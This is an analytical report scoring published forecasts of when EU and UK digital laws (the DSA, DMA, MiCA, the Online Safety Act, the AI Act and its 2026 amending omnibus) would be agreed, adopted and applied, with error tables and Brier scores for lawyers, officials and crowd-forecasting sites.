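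The French government tried to secure a deal on the DSA sooner than its official target. Electron Libre's *DSA* reported early in 2022 that the junior minister for digital affairs, Cédric O, wanted a deal by mid-March, around the start of Macron's re-election campaign. The outlet called this an "impossible deadline", and negotiators did miss it. They reached a deal on 23 April, after the first round of the presidential election and one day before the run-off. Vestager's forecast was more accurate. About three weeks before the deal, Foo quoted her for Reuters as saying that French leadership might allow an agreement before the end of April, with hard work and luck.

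Forecasts made after the DMA deal were nearly exact. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Vestager for the political agreement*, Vestager expected the DMA and DSA to be in force "sometime in October", and Agence Europe's *DMA, digital marketplace legislation rules come into force* (2022) reports that the DMA entered into force on 1 November. Freshfields (2022) expected the DMA to take effect in April 2023 and relayed Vestager's view that gatekeepers would have to comply by February 2024, both a month too early.

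Computing's *EU's Digital Markets Act will come into force next spring* (2022) later quoted Vestager as saying that the DMA would "enter into force next spring", which some readers took as a delay. A Commission spokesperson told Pinsent Masons (2022) that the plan was still entry into force in autumn 2022 and application in spring 2023, and both happened on schedule. Taken literally, Vestager's forecast was at least four months too late, but it was correct if she meant application, as she evidently did.

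| Made | Forecaster | Event | Date named | Signed error, DMA | Signed error, DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2020 | Vestager, "at best" | Adoption | Jun 2022 | no date given | +4 |
| Dec 2020 | Clifford Chance | Adoption | Jun to Dec 2022, at the earliest | 0 | 0 |
| Dec 2020 | Albright Stonebridge Group | Adoption | Jan 2023 or later | −6 or lower | −3 or lower |
| Dec 2020 | Axios | Entry into force | About Jan 2023 | −2 | −2 |
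| Sep 2021 | Vestager | Provisional agreement | Spring 2022 | 0 | 0 |
| Sep 2021 | Vestager | Entry into force | Jan 2023 | −2 | −2 |
| Dec 2021 | Clifford Chance | Application | Dec 2022 | +5 | none |
| Mar 2022 | Vestager | Entry into force | Oct 2022 | +1 | +1 |
| Mar 2022 | Freshfields | Application | Apr 2023 | +1 | none |

### MiCA and the wait after the deal

The Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) requires crypto firms to get a licence and regulates stablecoins, which are tokens meant to hold a steady value against a currency or other assets. The Commission proposed it on 24 September 2020 as part of a digital finance package. The Block's *New EU crypto assets rules to be released by 2024* (2020) had already reported a draft strategy under which the EU should "put in place a comprehensive framework" for crypto-assets by 2024. Linklaters' *The EU's proposal to regulate the crypto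 industry* described a more demanding aim of having all three regulations in the package in full effect by 2024.

MiCA entered into force on 29 June 2023. Its stablecoin rules applied from 30 June 2024 and the rest from 30 December 2024, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Key takeaways as MiCA reaches the finishing line* (2023). If "by 2024" meant having a law on the books before the year began, the EU met the target six months early. If it meant full effect by then, MiCA was 12 months late. If it meant full effect before the year ended, MiCA met the target by one day, but the package as a whole did not, because its regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms applied only from 17 January 2025. A target this ambiguous is not much use to a company deciding when to apply for a licence.

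Private forecasts from 2020 varied widely. *EU Markets in Crypto-assets*, from the consultancy Braithwate, predicted entry into force in 2021, at least 18 months too early. City A.M.'s *Introducing MiCA* (2020) predicted that the law would probably be in force "in some form" by 2024, which was safe and correct. The best forecast was in White & Case's *EU Regulation on Markets in Crypto-assets and DLT Pilot Regime*, which was based on a leaked draft and published before the official proposal. It estimated entry into force "in 2023 rather than 2022", citing, among other reasons, the unfinished text, the number of open issues and the political coordination still to come. The base rate of 18 months from proposal would have pointed to March 2022, but MiCA was signed in May 2023.

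Negotiators agreed on the EU's crypto-asset law on 30 June 2022, hours before the French presidency ended, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament/EU Council political agreement on EU crypto-asset framework* reported. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *EU agrees new rules to rein in Wild West crypto industry* (2022) expected the law to enter into force towards the end of 2022, with the stablecoin rules applying at the end of 2023 or early in 2024 and the remaining rules in mid-2024. The firm had the 12-month and 18-month transition periods right but expected the law to enter into force too soon, which made all three dates five or six months early.

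Translation delayed Parliament's vote on the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets (MiCA) regulation. Parliament had planned to vote by the end of 2022, but in November it postponed the vote to February 2023, and in January it postponed it again to April, according to The Block's *EU's final vote on MiCA regulation postponed until April*. A Parliament spokesperson called the delay "technical", since the text ran to almost 400 pages and the EU had to produce it in 24 official languages. Kitco's *MiCA vote postponed until April due to difficulties with its translation* (2023) gave the same explanation. Lawyers kept basing their forecasts on the latest schedule. In December, Schenk (2022), in *EU Markets in Crypto-Assets (MiCA) Regulation Expected to Enter into Force*, assumed the February vote would go ahead and expected the law to be in force early in 2023, three to five months too soon. Parliament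 voted on 20 April, and the Council adopted the text in May.

In summer 2022, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer allowed about six months between the deal on MiCA and its entry into force. The DMA, whose deal came three months before MiCA's, took seven, so the forecasts made that summer were not careless. But none of them seems to have given a range of dates. The GDPR had taken five months from deal to entry into force, and MiCA took 12. For an unpublished text of several hundred pages, "between December and the following summer" would have been a defensible forecast that a company could have planned around.

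### The UK Online Safety Act

In April 2019 the British government published a white paper, a statement of policy that precedes a bill, on making online services responsible for harm to their users. The Online Safety Act became law on 26 October 2023, 54 months later. By then the country was on its fourth prime minister since the white paper. The government's schedule slipped at nearly every stage:

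- **A bill in 2021.** In December 2020 the government promised an Online Safety Bill for the following year, as Meyer (2020), in *Big Tech risks big fines, and even breakup*, reported. Ministers published a draft in May 2021 and then let a committee of both Houses examine it. Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill's *Consideration of government's draft Online Safety Bill* (2021) records two ministers still answering questions about the draft that November. The bill itself reached Parliament in March 2022, three months late.
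- **Third reading in July 2022.** This is the last vote in the House of Commons before a bill goes to the House of Lords. Boris Johnson announced his resignation on 7 July, and the government took the bill off the schedule. ITPro's *UK government puts Online Safety Bill 'on ice'* blamed turmoil in the Conservative party and pointed out that the next prime minister could revise the bill or drop it. A government source preferred to cite "timetable pressure", according to Computer Weekly's *Government pauses Online Safety Bill's progress*. The vote took place in January 2023, an error of +6.
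- **Third reading on 1 November 2022.** Ministers had pledged that the bill would return in the autumn. Liz Truss then resigned, Rishi Sunak took office on 25 October, and the government removed the bill again, as PoliticsHome's *Flagship Online Safety Bill Delayed For Second Time In Four Months* reported. On 26 October, in a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2022), an MP was still telling the Commons that the bill would be back the next week. The error was +2.
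- **Progress "within the next few weeks".** A source in the digital ministry gave this estimate after the November date fell through, explaining that MPs needed time to read new amendments, according to TechCrunch's *UK government denies fresh delay to Online Safety Bill will derail it*. The Commons resumed work on 5 December, which is about right for a vague promise.
- **Royal Assent early in 2023.** Royal Assent is the monarch's formal approval, which makes a bill law. Ofcom, the regulator that would enforce the Act, used this date in its July 2022 plan, and Linklaters' *The UK's Online Safety Bill* (2023) reported the revised date, autumn 2023. The original was seven to nine months early and the revision was correct.

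Parallel Parliament's *Private Notice Question* (2022) records a member of the House of Lords saying in November 2022 that peers had been told the Online Safety Bill had to reach them by the end of the month to pass in that session of Parliament. British bills normally die when a session ends. UK Parliament's list of the bill's versions shows that it reached the Lords on 18 January 2023, seven weeks after the deadline. It still passed in the same session, which the government, which controlled the calendar and had made the bill a priority, let run until 26 October 2023, the day of Royal Assent. A forecaster who treated the deadline as fixed would have put the chance of passage that session far too low.

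The Online Safety Act took 19 months from the bill's introduction, the same as the DMA took from proposal to adoption, but the bill itself came nearly three years after the white paper. The changes of prime minister in 2022 explain most of the error in Ofcom's forecast, since the July 2022 vote was delayed by six months and the forecast was off by seven to nine. They explain none of the gap between the white paper and the bill.

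### Why the EU laws moved faster

The EU files ran through the same stages at quite different speeds. The table gives rounded months.

| Law | Proposal to deal | Council position to deal | Deal to entry into force | Entry into force to application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMA | 15 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| DSA | 16 | 5 | 7 | 15 |
| MiCA | 21 | 7 | 12 | 12 (stablecoins) and 18 |

The wait between the Council's position and the deal varies less than any other column in the table. For the GDPR it was six months, within the range of the newer laws. The exception is the ePrivacy Regulation, which had a Council position in 2021 but never reached a deal. The interval therefore helps predict when a successful file will reach a deal, but is little help in predicting whether a file will succeed.

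The French presidency's priorities affected when the laws were agreed, though probably less than the French government would claim. The country holding the presidency chairs the Council's meetings and negotiates for the governments, so France could schedule trilogues around its own deadline. Bird & Bird's *Largest online platforms prepare for sweeping digital regulation after landmark agreement* credited the presidency with driving the DMA talks, which took less than three months. MiCA's trilogues began on 31 March and ended on the presidency's last evening, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital finance*, and the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. But France inherited agreed Council positions on all three files, whereas Ireland pushed the GDPR in 2013 without one and failed to secure a deal.

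Election timing also helped the EU laws. The European Parliament's term ran from 2019 to 2024, and the Commission made all three proposals in its first half, so none had to carry over into a new Parliament. In her remarks on the DMA deal, Vestager noted that the whole process would fit inside one mandate. The French presidential election gave negotiators a reason to hurry. Britain had no general election between December 2019 and July 2024, but the change of leaders within the governing party affected the timetable much as an election would have, which a forecaster who checked only the electoral calendar would have missed.

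The number of contested issues is harder to compare. Portuese counted 1,199 amendments to the DMA in Parliament's lead committee, against more than 3,000 for the GDPR, but amendment counts are a crude measure because one dispute can generate hundreds of amendments or only one. The content of the disputes is more informative. The DSA left the definition of illegal content to national and other EU laws and, as Albright Stonebridge Group noted, did not require platforms to remove content that is harmful but legal. The British bill originally included duties covering legal material that might harm adults. The Sunak government removed them in November 2022, which was one reason MPs had new amendments to consider.

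Britain was faster in the final stage. The two Houses were still exchanging amendments to the Online Safety Bill in mid-September 2023, and the bill, which was written in only one language, became law six weeks later. The EU took seven months to get from a deal to a law in force for the DMA and the DSA, and a year for MiCA.

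## Adoption of the EU AI Act, 2021–2024

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and requires testing, documentation and human oversight for "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, four months after the DMA and the DSA and under the same procedure. Negotiators took almost 32 months to agree on the AI Act, after agreeing on each of the other two laws within about 16 months.

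Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 9 December 2023, Parliament voted for the text on 13 March 2024, and the Council followed on 21 May, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Timeline of Developments* and Digital Policy Alert's *Published AI regulation proposal includes conformity assessment and registration requirements*. The Official Journal published the Act on 12 July, and it entered into force on 1 August. Until the autumn of 2022, nearly every date forecasters gave for the Act was at least six months too early. People close to the talks then began to predict, correctly, that a deal would come at the end of 2023.

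### Estimates made in 2021 and 2022

The Commission gave no adoption date in the questions and answers it issued with the proposal. The "Next steps" section, which the transatlantic business chamber EACCNY reprinted in *New rules for Artificial Intelligence*, says only that Parliament and the member states still have to adopt the text. The proposal's budget table, reproduced by EU Monitor (2024), shows that the Commission's digital department planned to spend €0.76 million a year on staff for the law, starting in 2023. If the department meant to hire once the law existed, it expected the law 8 to 19 months too early. Departments also hire ahead of a law, though, so this is weak evidence of what the Commission expected.

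Lawyers made more specific forecasts. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU proposes new artificial intelligence regulation* (2021) noted the planned two-year transition and said the requirements could apply as early as 2024, which would have required the law to enter into force in 2022. Freshfields' *The EU's proposed AI Regulation* expected negotiators to need 18 to 24 months to finalise the text, which pointed to a deal between October 2022 and April 2023, 8 to 14 months before the actual one. The firm also said the regulation could "theoretically" apply from early or mid-2024, but even its shortest estimate of 18 months, followed by a two-year transition, would have put application in October 2024 or later.

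An estimate of 18 to 24 months was reasonable, and it proved right for the DMA and the DSA. The 18-month average for first-reading files would have put the AI Act's signature in October 2022, 20 months early. Forecasters who avoided dates did better, but their forecasts gave little information. National Law Review (2021) predicted that negotiations would continue "well into 2022". Design & Reuse published *The EU's AI rules will likely take over a year* in February 2022, almost 22 months before negotiators reached agreement.

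During 2022 the forecasts barely moved, although the file was falling behind:

- In April, Ada Lovelace Institute's *Expert explainer* (2022) expected Parliament to vote in November, trilogues to begin in December, and the Act to become law in the first half of 2023.
- In June, BigDATAwire's *Europe's AI Act Would Regulate Tech Globally* (2022) reported that experts thought the law could take effect at the beginning of 2023.
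- In September, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, said that the institutions could strike an agreement by mid-2023. According to IAPP's *CEPS publishes EU AI Act report* (2022), CEPS added that this might depend on whether they could converge on the definition of AI, the risk categories, governance and enforcement.
- In November, Heuking's *The New EU Regulation on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) expected Parliament to decide that year and final adoption "as early as the beginning of 2023".

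The table gives the signed error of each forecast date, in months, against each of the five events that could count as the law "passing". Where a forecaster named a period, the table uses the end of that period.

| Date named | Forecasters and the event they named | Deal, Dec 2023 | Parliament's vote, Mar 2024 | Council's vote, May 2024 | Publication, Jul 2024 | Entry into force, Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
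| Jan 2023 | BigDATAwire (taking effect), Heuking (adoption) | +11 | +14 | +16 | +18 | +19 |
| Jun 2023 | CEPS (agreement), Ada Lovelace Institute (becoming law) | +6 | +9 | +11 | +13 | +14 |
| Dec 2023 | Parliament's negotiators, from early 2023 (agreement) | 0 | +3 | +5 | +7 | +8 |

CEPS came closest in 2022. It specified that it was forecasting the agreement, missed the date by six months, and said what the date depended on. Heuking's forecast is the hardest to defend because neither Parliament nor the Council had a position when the firm published it. Even the DMA, which moved unusually fast, had needed seven months from Parliament's position to the Council's final vote.

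Several of these forecasters gave only an earliest date, but readers could still plan around it, as with the ePrivacy Regulation. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) correctly judged that the Act was unlikely to enter into force before early 2023. It then based a compliance deadline on that earliest date, concluding that providers of high-risk systems "therefore have time until early 2025", or 2026 if governments got the longer transition they wanted.

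### Parliament's missed dates

Parliament caused most of the delay to the AI Act, whereas governments had caused most of the delay to the GDPR. Parliament's committees argued for more than six months over which of them would lead, then settled on two lead negotiators (co-rapporteurs): Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, and Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat. In early 2022 the co-rapporteurs planned a draft report in April, a compromise by September and a final vote in November. IAPP called the timetable "particularly ambitious" because having two leads would involve twice as many people.

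The draft report did arrive in April. Members then tabled more than 3,300 amendments, a few hundred more than for the GDPR, according to Bracy's *A look at European Parliament's AI Act negotiations* (November 2022). By November, Parliament was aiming for a vote in the first quarter of 2023. Kai Zenner, head of office for the German member Axel Voss, expected the full chamber to vote by the end of March and trilogues to begin in April. In mid-December, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2022) reported that the plan to reach a compromise before the end of the year had been "too optimistic".

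The governments had also been slow at first. Slovenia, which chaired the Council's talks in late 2021, wanted compromise wording for 15 articles but produced it for only seven. Ministers still adopted their position on 6 December 2022, six months before Parliament adopted its own.

In early 2023, Parliament's negotiators still hoped to finish the law that year. At the CES technology trade show in Las Vegas, Laura Caroli, a parliamentary assistant who led the technical talks, forecast a vote by March, approval by the end of 2023 and application in 2026, according to AI Business' *EU's AI Act Agreement Expected by March, CES Speaker Reveals*. In February Tudorache told Reuters that he hoped for a common position in early March and a deal with governments by the end of the year, but conceded that the work had taken "slightly longer than I initially thought". Mukherjee and Foo, in *EU lawmakers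 aim for common position on draft AI rules*, also reported that several experts expected a bottleneck and a delay.

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. The date planned in early 2022 was seven months too early, and the dates planned in November 2022 and February 2023 were about three months too early. The experts were right about the bottleneck, and the negotiators about the end of the year. Caroli's forecast of 2026 matched the general date of application in the Act as adopted, although the EU has since postponed the high-risk rules, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence*.

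The GDPR would have been a better guide than any of these plans. Parliament took 26 months to reach its position on the GDPR, and trilogues then took six. Both stages took the same time for the AI Act. A forecaster who applied the GDPR's figures in mid-2022, after the amendments had been tabled, would have predicted Parliament's vote for June 2023 and a deal for December. The right precedent is easier to pick in hindsight, and the DMA would have given much earlier dates, but the number of amendments was a public sign that the AI Act resembled the GDPR more than the DMA.

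### What ChatGPT changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, days before the EU governments adopted their position. The Commission had written the proposal as a product safety law that set a system's duties by its intended use. Regulators could classify a system that marks exams this way, but a chatbot that can write essays, contracts and computer code has no single place in the scheme. Euronews' *The EU's AI Act* reported that Iverna McGowan of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told the Associated Press that regulating the models behind such systems "goes against the logic of the entire law".

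By early 2022, diplomats in the Council had added a category for "general purpose" AI but had not agreed whether the developer or the company using the model should be responsible. The Czech presidency's draft of October 2022 left the duties for the Commission to set later. Governments settled their text before the public had used a product like ChatGPT. After ChatGPT's release, Parliament extended the Act to foundation models, the large systems on which developers build such products. In May 2023 Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's digital chief, said the Council was much closer to the original proposal than Parliament was (Neves, 2023, *EU Commission expects first bloc-wide AI law to be adopted this year*).

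The gap caused the last crisis of the talks. In early November 2023, Zenner reported agreement on a "two-tiered approach" to foundation models. By the start of December, France, Germany and Italy were arguing for self-regulation, which observers saw as an effort to protect European developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The final text kept two tiers, with heavier duties for the most powerful models (slides by André, a Commission official, in *Standardisation work in support of AI Act*).

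ChatGPT affected the timetable less than the text. Parliament's vote slipped by seven months, from November 2022 to June 2023. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Parliament had already postponed the vote to the first quarter of 2023, which accounts for four of those months. ChatGPT explains at most the other three, and in January 2023 AI Business blamed the delay on a dispute over biometric identification, such as facial recognition by the police. The target of a deal by the end of 2023 did not change. Public attention may have helped negotiators meet it by making failure more embarrassing, though that is hard to test.

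### A 50-50 chance

The end-of-2023 target lasted longer than the earlier ones partly because the negotiators had set it differently. Parliament's planners had estimated their dates from the stage the file had reached. In November 2022, Zenner instead worked back from the next European elections and concluded that negotiators "would need to finish by the end of 2023". Bracy warned that the Act might otherwise share the fate of the ePrivacy Regulation.

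An approaching European election does not guarantee a deal, but the Parliament and the Council both had positions on the AI Act a year before the 2024 election, unlike on the GDPR before the 2014 one. In May 2023 Vestager thought that, with hard work, they "could have a result by the end of the year". Responsible AI Institute's *The EU AI Act Explained* (2023) went a little further, relaying experts' estimate that the law might pass as early as the fourth quarter of that year. That was correct for the deal but five to seven months early for the Council's vote.

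Confidence fell in the autumn. After an 18-hour trilogue on 27 October, Zenner told a conference in Boston that the Act had "a 50-50 chance" of passing before the elections of June 2024. If it did not, he expected a delay until early 2025. IAPP (2023) reported his reasons. Negotiators had left more than 100 lines of text unresolved, and they had set aside the design of the enforcement body and every reference to "legally protected interests" such as health and democracy. If they did not finish by the 6 December session, translators and lawyer-linguists would not have time to prepare the text for Parliament's vote.

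Tudorache was also noncommittal. The week before that session, he told an audience in Brussels that there was "a good chance" it would be the last, but an equal chance that negotiators would need more time. Nick Reiners of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, saw a "small" but growing chance that the institutions would not agree before the elections, and thought they might have to finish in the new year.

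The negotiators reached a deal in that session, which ran from 6 to 8 December. Whether the Act "passed before the elections" depends on which event counts as passage. The Council voted about two weeks before the elections, but the Act was published and entered into force after them. If the Council's vote counts, Zenner's 50% earns a Brier score of 0.25, though one success cannot show that 50% was too low. Reiners gave no figure for his doubts, so they cannot be scored, but "small" implied a probability on the correct side of 50%.

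Zenner's reasoning is easier to check than his number. He wrote that the talks could succeed if negotiators settled the main political points in December, worked through the technical details in a few weeks and fixed the biggest problems by early February. That is close to what happened, and the governments' ambassadors endorsed the final text on 2 February. He also assumed that the lawyer-linguists had to finish before Parliament could vote, as they had with MiCA. But Parliament voted on the AI Act on 13 March, by 523 to 46, and legal experts revised the text afterwards, as *ToC of AI Act Final version* (2024) explains. This saved time that he had thought Parliament did not have.

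Tudorache's remark is harder to read as a forecast, because a negotiator who publicly calls a deal certain gives the other side a reason to hold out. He also told the same audience, "We're going to keep you guessing until the very last moment".

### From the deal to the Official Journal

After December the outcome was no longer in much doubt, and forecasters were predicting dates for formal steps.

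| Made | Forecaster | Publication | Signed error | Entry into force | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 | William Fry | Mid-2024 | 0 | none given | none |
| Mar 2024 | Future of Privacy Forum | May | +2 | May or June | +2 to +3 |
| Early Apr 2024 | Commission | June | +1 | June | +2 |
| Apr 2024 | *Taxonomy to Regulation* | May to July | 0 | none given | none |
| After 21 May 2024 | Freshfields | By end of June | +1 | July | +1 |
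| 10 Jun 2024 | Bertuzzi | Second half of July | 0 | August | 0 |
| 20 Jun 2024 | Osborne Clarke | Mid-July | 0 | Early August | 0 |

Forecasts that gave a range or a loose date were right. *Provisional Timeline for the AI Act* (2024), by the Irish law firm William Fry, correctly gave 13 February for the committee vote and March for the full chamber's vote, but only "mid 2024" for publication. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) gave a three-month range, and the actual date fell in the last month. More precise forecasts repeatedly proved too early. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, expected both the Council's vote and publication in May, but was right only about the vote. In April the Commission expected publication and entry into force in June, according to Kroet's *Commission presses governments to appoint AI regulators* (2024). From March to early June the expected publication date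 stayed one or two months away, as had happened on a larger scale with the GDPR.

The steps after Parliament's vote took longer than these forecasters allowed. Legal experts corrected the text in the spring, and the presidents of Parliament and the Council were due to sign it on 13 June. Publication took another month. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU's AI rulebook to be published in July*, wrote on 10 June that publication had no fixed date. Ten days later, EU officials told Osborne Clarke (2024) that it had slipped to mid-July, and some commentators were suggesting 12 July, the day the Act was published.

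A simple calculation on the day of the deal would have matched the best of the earlier forecasts. The DMA and the DSA had each taken seven months from deal to entry into force. Adding seven months to the date of the AI Act deal, 9 December 2023, gives early July 2024, less than a month before the Act entered into force. Nearly all of the Act's compliance deadlines count from entry into force, so a delay of a month or two postpones them too. The Future of Privacy Forum had told companies that the bans would start to apply in December 2024, but they applied from February 2025.

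### What the crowds forecast

Metaculus, one of two websites that asked volunteers to forecast the Act's progress, combines the probabilities or dates its users submit. On 21 December 2021, PhilippSchoenegger (2021) asked users *When will the EU pass the AI Act?*, and 55 people answered. Their final median forecast was 30 May 2024, nine days after the Council's vote on 21 May, the date the question resolved.

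The final median is impressive, but it is a weak test of forecasting accuracy because users could revise their answers while the question was open. By the spring of 2024, Parliament had voted and only the Council's approval remained. The Future of Privacy Forum had already named May in its March timeline. A company deciding when to prepare would have wanted the median from 2022, when most published forecasts were a year or more too early. The final median does not show what that earlier median was.

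Metaculus' *Will the EU Parliament endorse a negotiating mandate for the AI Act* (2023) opened on 3 June 2023 and asked whether Parliament would do so before 16 June. The 33 forecasters put the probability at 62%. Parliament endorsed the mandate on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, so the Brier score is (1 − 0.62)² = 0.14, somewhat better than the 0.25 of a coin toss. Given the size of the majority, the mandate was probably never at risk of defeat, so the forecasters' doubt must have been mostly about the date, which was understandable after the previous year's delays.

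Metaculus' *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (2023) opened in October 2023 and ended at 99%, with 92 forecasters. The answer was yes, so the score is almost 0. Like the median of 30 May, the 99% forecast dates from the end of the forecasting period, after the dispute with France, Germany and Italy was over. The question resolved on 12 July 2024, when the Act was published, whereas the question about the Act "passing" had resolved seven weeks earlier, on the Council's vote.

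The other site, Good Judgment Open, is a public forecasting platform run by Good Judgment, a company that grew out of a US government forecasting tournament. Its *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* (2023) opened on 22 December 2023 and asked whether the Official Journal would publish the Act before 25 May 2024. The Journal did not publish it by then, and the crowd's final forecast of 16% gave a Brier score of 0.16² = 0.026.

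Even the crowd's final forecast of 16% was too high, because the Council had approved the Act only four days before the deadline and the presidents had yet to sign it. The leaderboard on Good Judgment Open suggests that earlier forecasts were much worse. The site adds the squared errors for Yes and No, so scores run from 0 (best) to 2, and it ranks users by how far their average score falls below the median user's. The most accurate user beat the median by 0.98. Since no score can be lower than 0, the median score must have averaged at least 0.98 while the question was open. Someone who gave publication a 70% chance throughout would have scored 0.98, which is 0.49 on the scale from 0 to 1, about twice the 0.25 for a constant 50% forecast.

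The crowd thus seems to have shared the lawyers' and officials' optimism about the last formal steps, and to have dropped it only as the deadline approached. Only 40 people took part, against an average of 156 on the site's older questions. Past laws gave less reason for optimism. Of the GDPR, the DMA, the DSA and MiCA, only the GDPR had gone from deal to publication within the roughly five and a half months the question allowed. A forecaster who gave a 25% chance based on that one case in four, and never updated it, would have scored 0.06.

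## When the AI Act's rules apply, 2024–2026

After the AI Act entered into force, companies planned around the application dates in its text. When legislators write that a duty will begin in two years, they are implicitly predicting that regulators, technical rules and companies will be ready by then, and that nobody will change the date.

A date in a statute should be more reliable than a forecast of when a bill will pass, because inaction by legislators delays a bill but not a date already in law. The GDPR, the DMA, the DSA and MiCA began to apply on the dates in their final texts, and the AI Act's first two dates also held. Its main date, 2 August 2026, held only in part. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed the rules on high-risk systems.

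### The 2024 schedule

The Act set different start dates for its rules. The bans applied from 2 February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots, followed on 2 August 2025. Most other rules were due on 2 August 2026, including transparency rules for AI-generated content and rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and policing. The high-risk rules for AI in products already regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and toys, were due on 2 August 2027.

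Companies and their advisers treated these dates as settled. Roccia (2026), in *A view from Brussels*, recalled that the 2026 deadline "was clear" and that everyone began working toward it while watching the slow progress of technical standards. In April 2026 the European Commission's help desk for the Act still listed 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 as the remaining dates. These were still the legal dates, although the Commission had proposed changing both five months earlier.

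### The missing standards

The high-risk rules require, for example, suitable data and human oversight, but give little detail on what is good enough. Harmonised standards are meant to fill in that detail, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply.

The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023, a year before the Act was adopted, and set a deadline of April 2025. They missed it, and in June 2025 the Commission moved the deadline to August 2025, which they also missed. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development, according to a timeline by the European Parliamentary Research Service. The signed error for that standard is +18 months against the original deadline and +14 against the revised one. As with the GDPR in 2013 and 2014, the revised date was soon and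 bore little relation to how much work was left.

*European Commission hints at delaying the AI Act* (2025), published in June on the law firm Covington's Inside Global Tech, reported that Poland, then chairing the Council, had proposed moving the Act's dates. It also noted that the EU had postponed its deforestation law by a year in 2024 and parts of two sustainability directives in 2025, with the second postponement taking under seven weeks from proposal to publication. These precedents made a delay to the AI Act much easier to imagine than the record of the GDPR or the DMA did.

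### "There is no pause"

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in early June 2025 that the EU should not rule out postponing parts of the Act if standards and guidelines were not ready in time. A month later she promised a decision by late August (Roccia, 2025, *A view from Brussels*). On 3 July nearly 50 chief executives of European companies called for a two-year halt to the rules on general-purpose models and high-risk systems.

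The next day a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, rejected the idea. "There is no grace period. There is no pause," he said, citing "legal deadlines established in a legal text", according to Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025). Four and a half months later the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

Regnier was right about the nearest deadline, 2 August 2025, when the rules for general-purpose models began to apply. By 4 July there was almost no way to stop them. Inside Global Tech had calculated that Parliament and the Council would need to agree on any postponement before 10 July, because Parliament's last session before the summer break was that week. Legislators still had 13 months to change the law before the high-risk rules applied.

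The press and compliance firms passed on his statement in stronger or weaker forms:

- Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* (2025) added the words "at this stage", which proved to be the important ones.
- IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* (2025) tied the firm stance to the Commission's legal obligation to keep to the deadlines.
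- TechRepublic's *EU Will Not Delay AI Act By Two Years* was literally correct, since the longest delay came to 16 months, but few readers will have taken it that way.
- Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act delay officially ruled out* (2025) told the compliance firm's clients that the Commission had "definitively ruled out" any delay. Read as a 0% chance, that earns a Brier score of 1.

As a spokesman, Regnier could only state current policy and could not bind the Commission or the legislators. Virkkunen's remark was the more useful forecast because it depended on whether the standards had arrived, which anyone could check in August.

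### Whether the amending law would arrive in time

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would start after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available. The Annex III rules would start six months after that confirmation, and no later than December 2027. The Annex I rules would start twelve months after it, and no later than August 2028. The Commission blamed the delay on late standards and guidance, and on member states that had been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the Act.

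The Omnibus had to be in force before 2 August 2026 to have any effect. That left eight and a half months to pass it, half the average for files agreed at first reading. The directive postponing the sustainability rules took less than two months, but it only changed dates. The Omnibus also changed who supervises AI systems, which systems companies must register and what training they must give their staff, and any of these changes could delay the rest.

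The forecasts were good. In early 2026 Kennedys told clients in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* (2026) that legislators would probably adopt the changes to the timetable, because these altered when the duties began but not their content. In February, Roccia relayed a timeline from Parliament officials in which companies would have no clarity before May and the Omnibus would apply by late July in the "optimistic scenario". Roccia also noted that drafts in both the Council and Parliament had replaced the Commission's conditional start with fixed dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and thought these might be adopted, which they were.

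As trilogues began, A&O Shearman also expected the fixed dates to survive, but its *Digital Omnibus on AI* advised companies to keep planning for 2 August 2026. Ropes & Gray's lawyers thought a deal was possible on 28 April and formal adoption likely by July, though they called the goal ambitious in *AI Omnibus Trilogue Underway* (2026).

The 28 April session failed after 12 hours. Both sides had already agreed on the new dates, but Parliament wanted to move product laws, such as those on medical devices and toys, out of the Act's direct reach, and the Council refused. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, had recently backed looser rules for industrial AI. Bracy (2026) warned in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* that the Annex III rules could now apply on the original date, and quoted Laura Caroli, a former negotiator, who saw "still a small window to fix this".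 Conventus Law (2026) described 2 August as "the hard wall" and reported that Cyprus, which chaired the Council, wanted to close the file by the end of its term on 30 June.

Fazlioglu (2026) reported in *Rewriting the rules of AI* that negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. They exempted machinery from the Act's direct rules and left the other product laws in place, with a mechanism for resolving overlaps.

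| Made | Forecaster | Event | Date named | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2026 | Parliament officials, "optimistic scenario" | Entry into force | Late Jul 2026 | 0 |
| Apr 2026 | Ropes & Gray | Provisional agreement | 28 Apr 2026, at the earliest | 0 |
| Apr 2026 | Ropes & Gray | Adoption | By Jul 2026 | 0 |
| Spring 2026 | Cypriot presidency | File closed | By 30 Jun 2026 | 0 |
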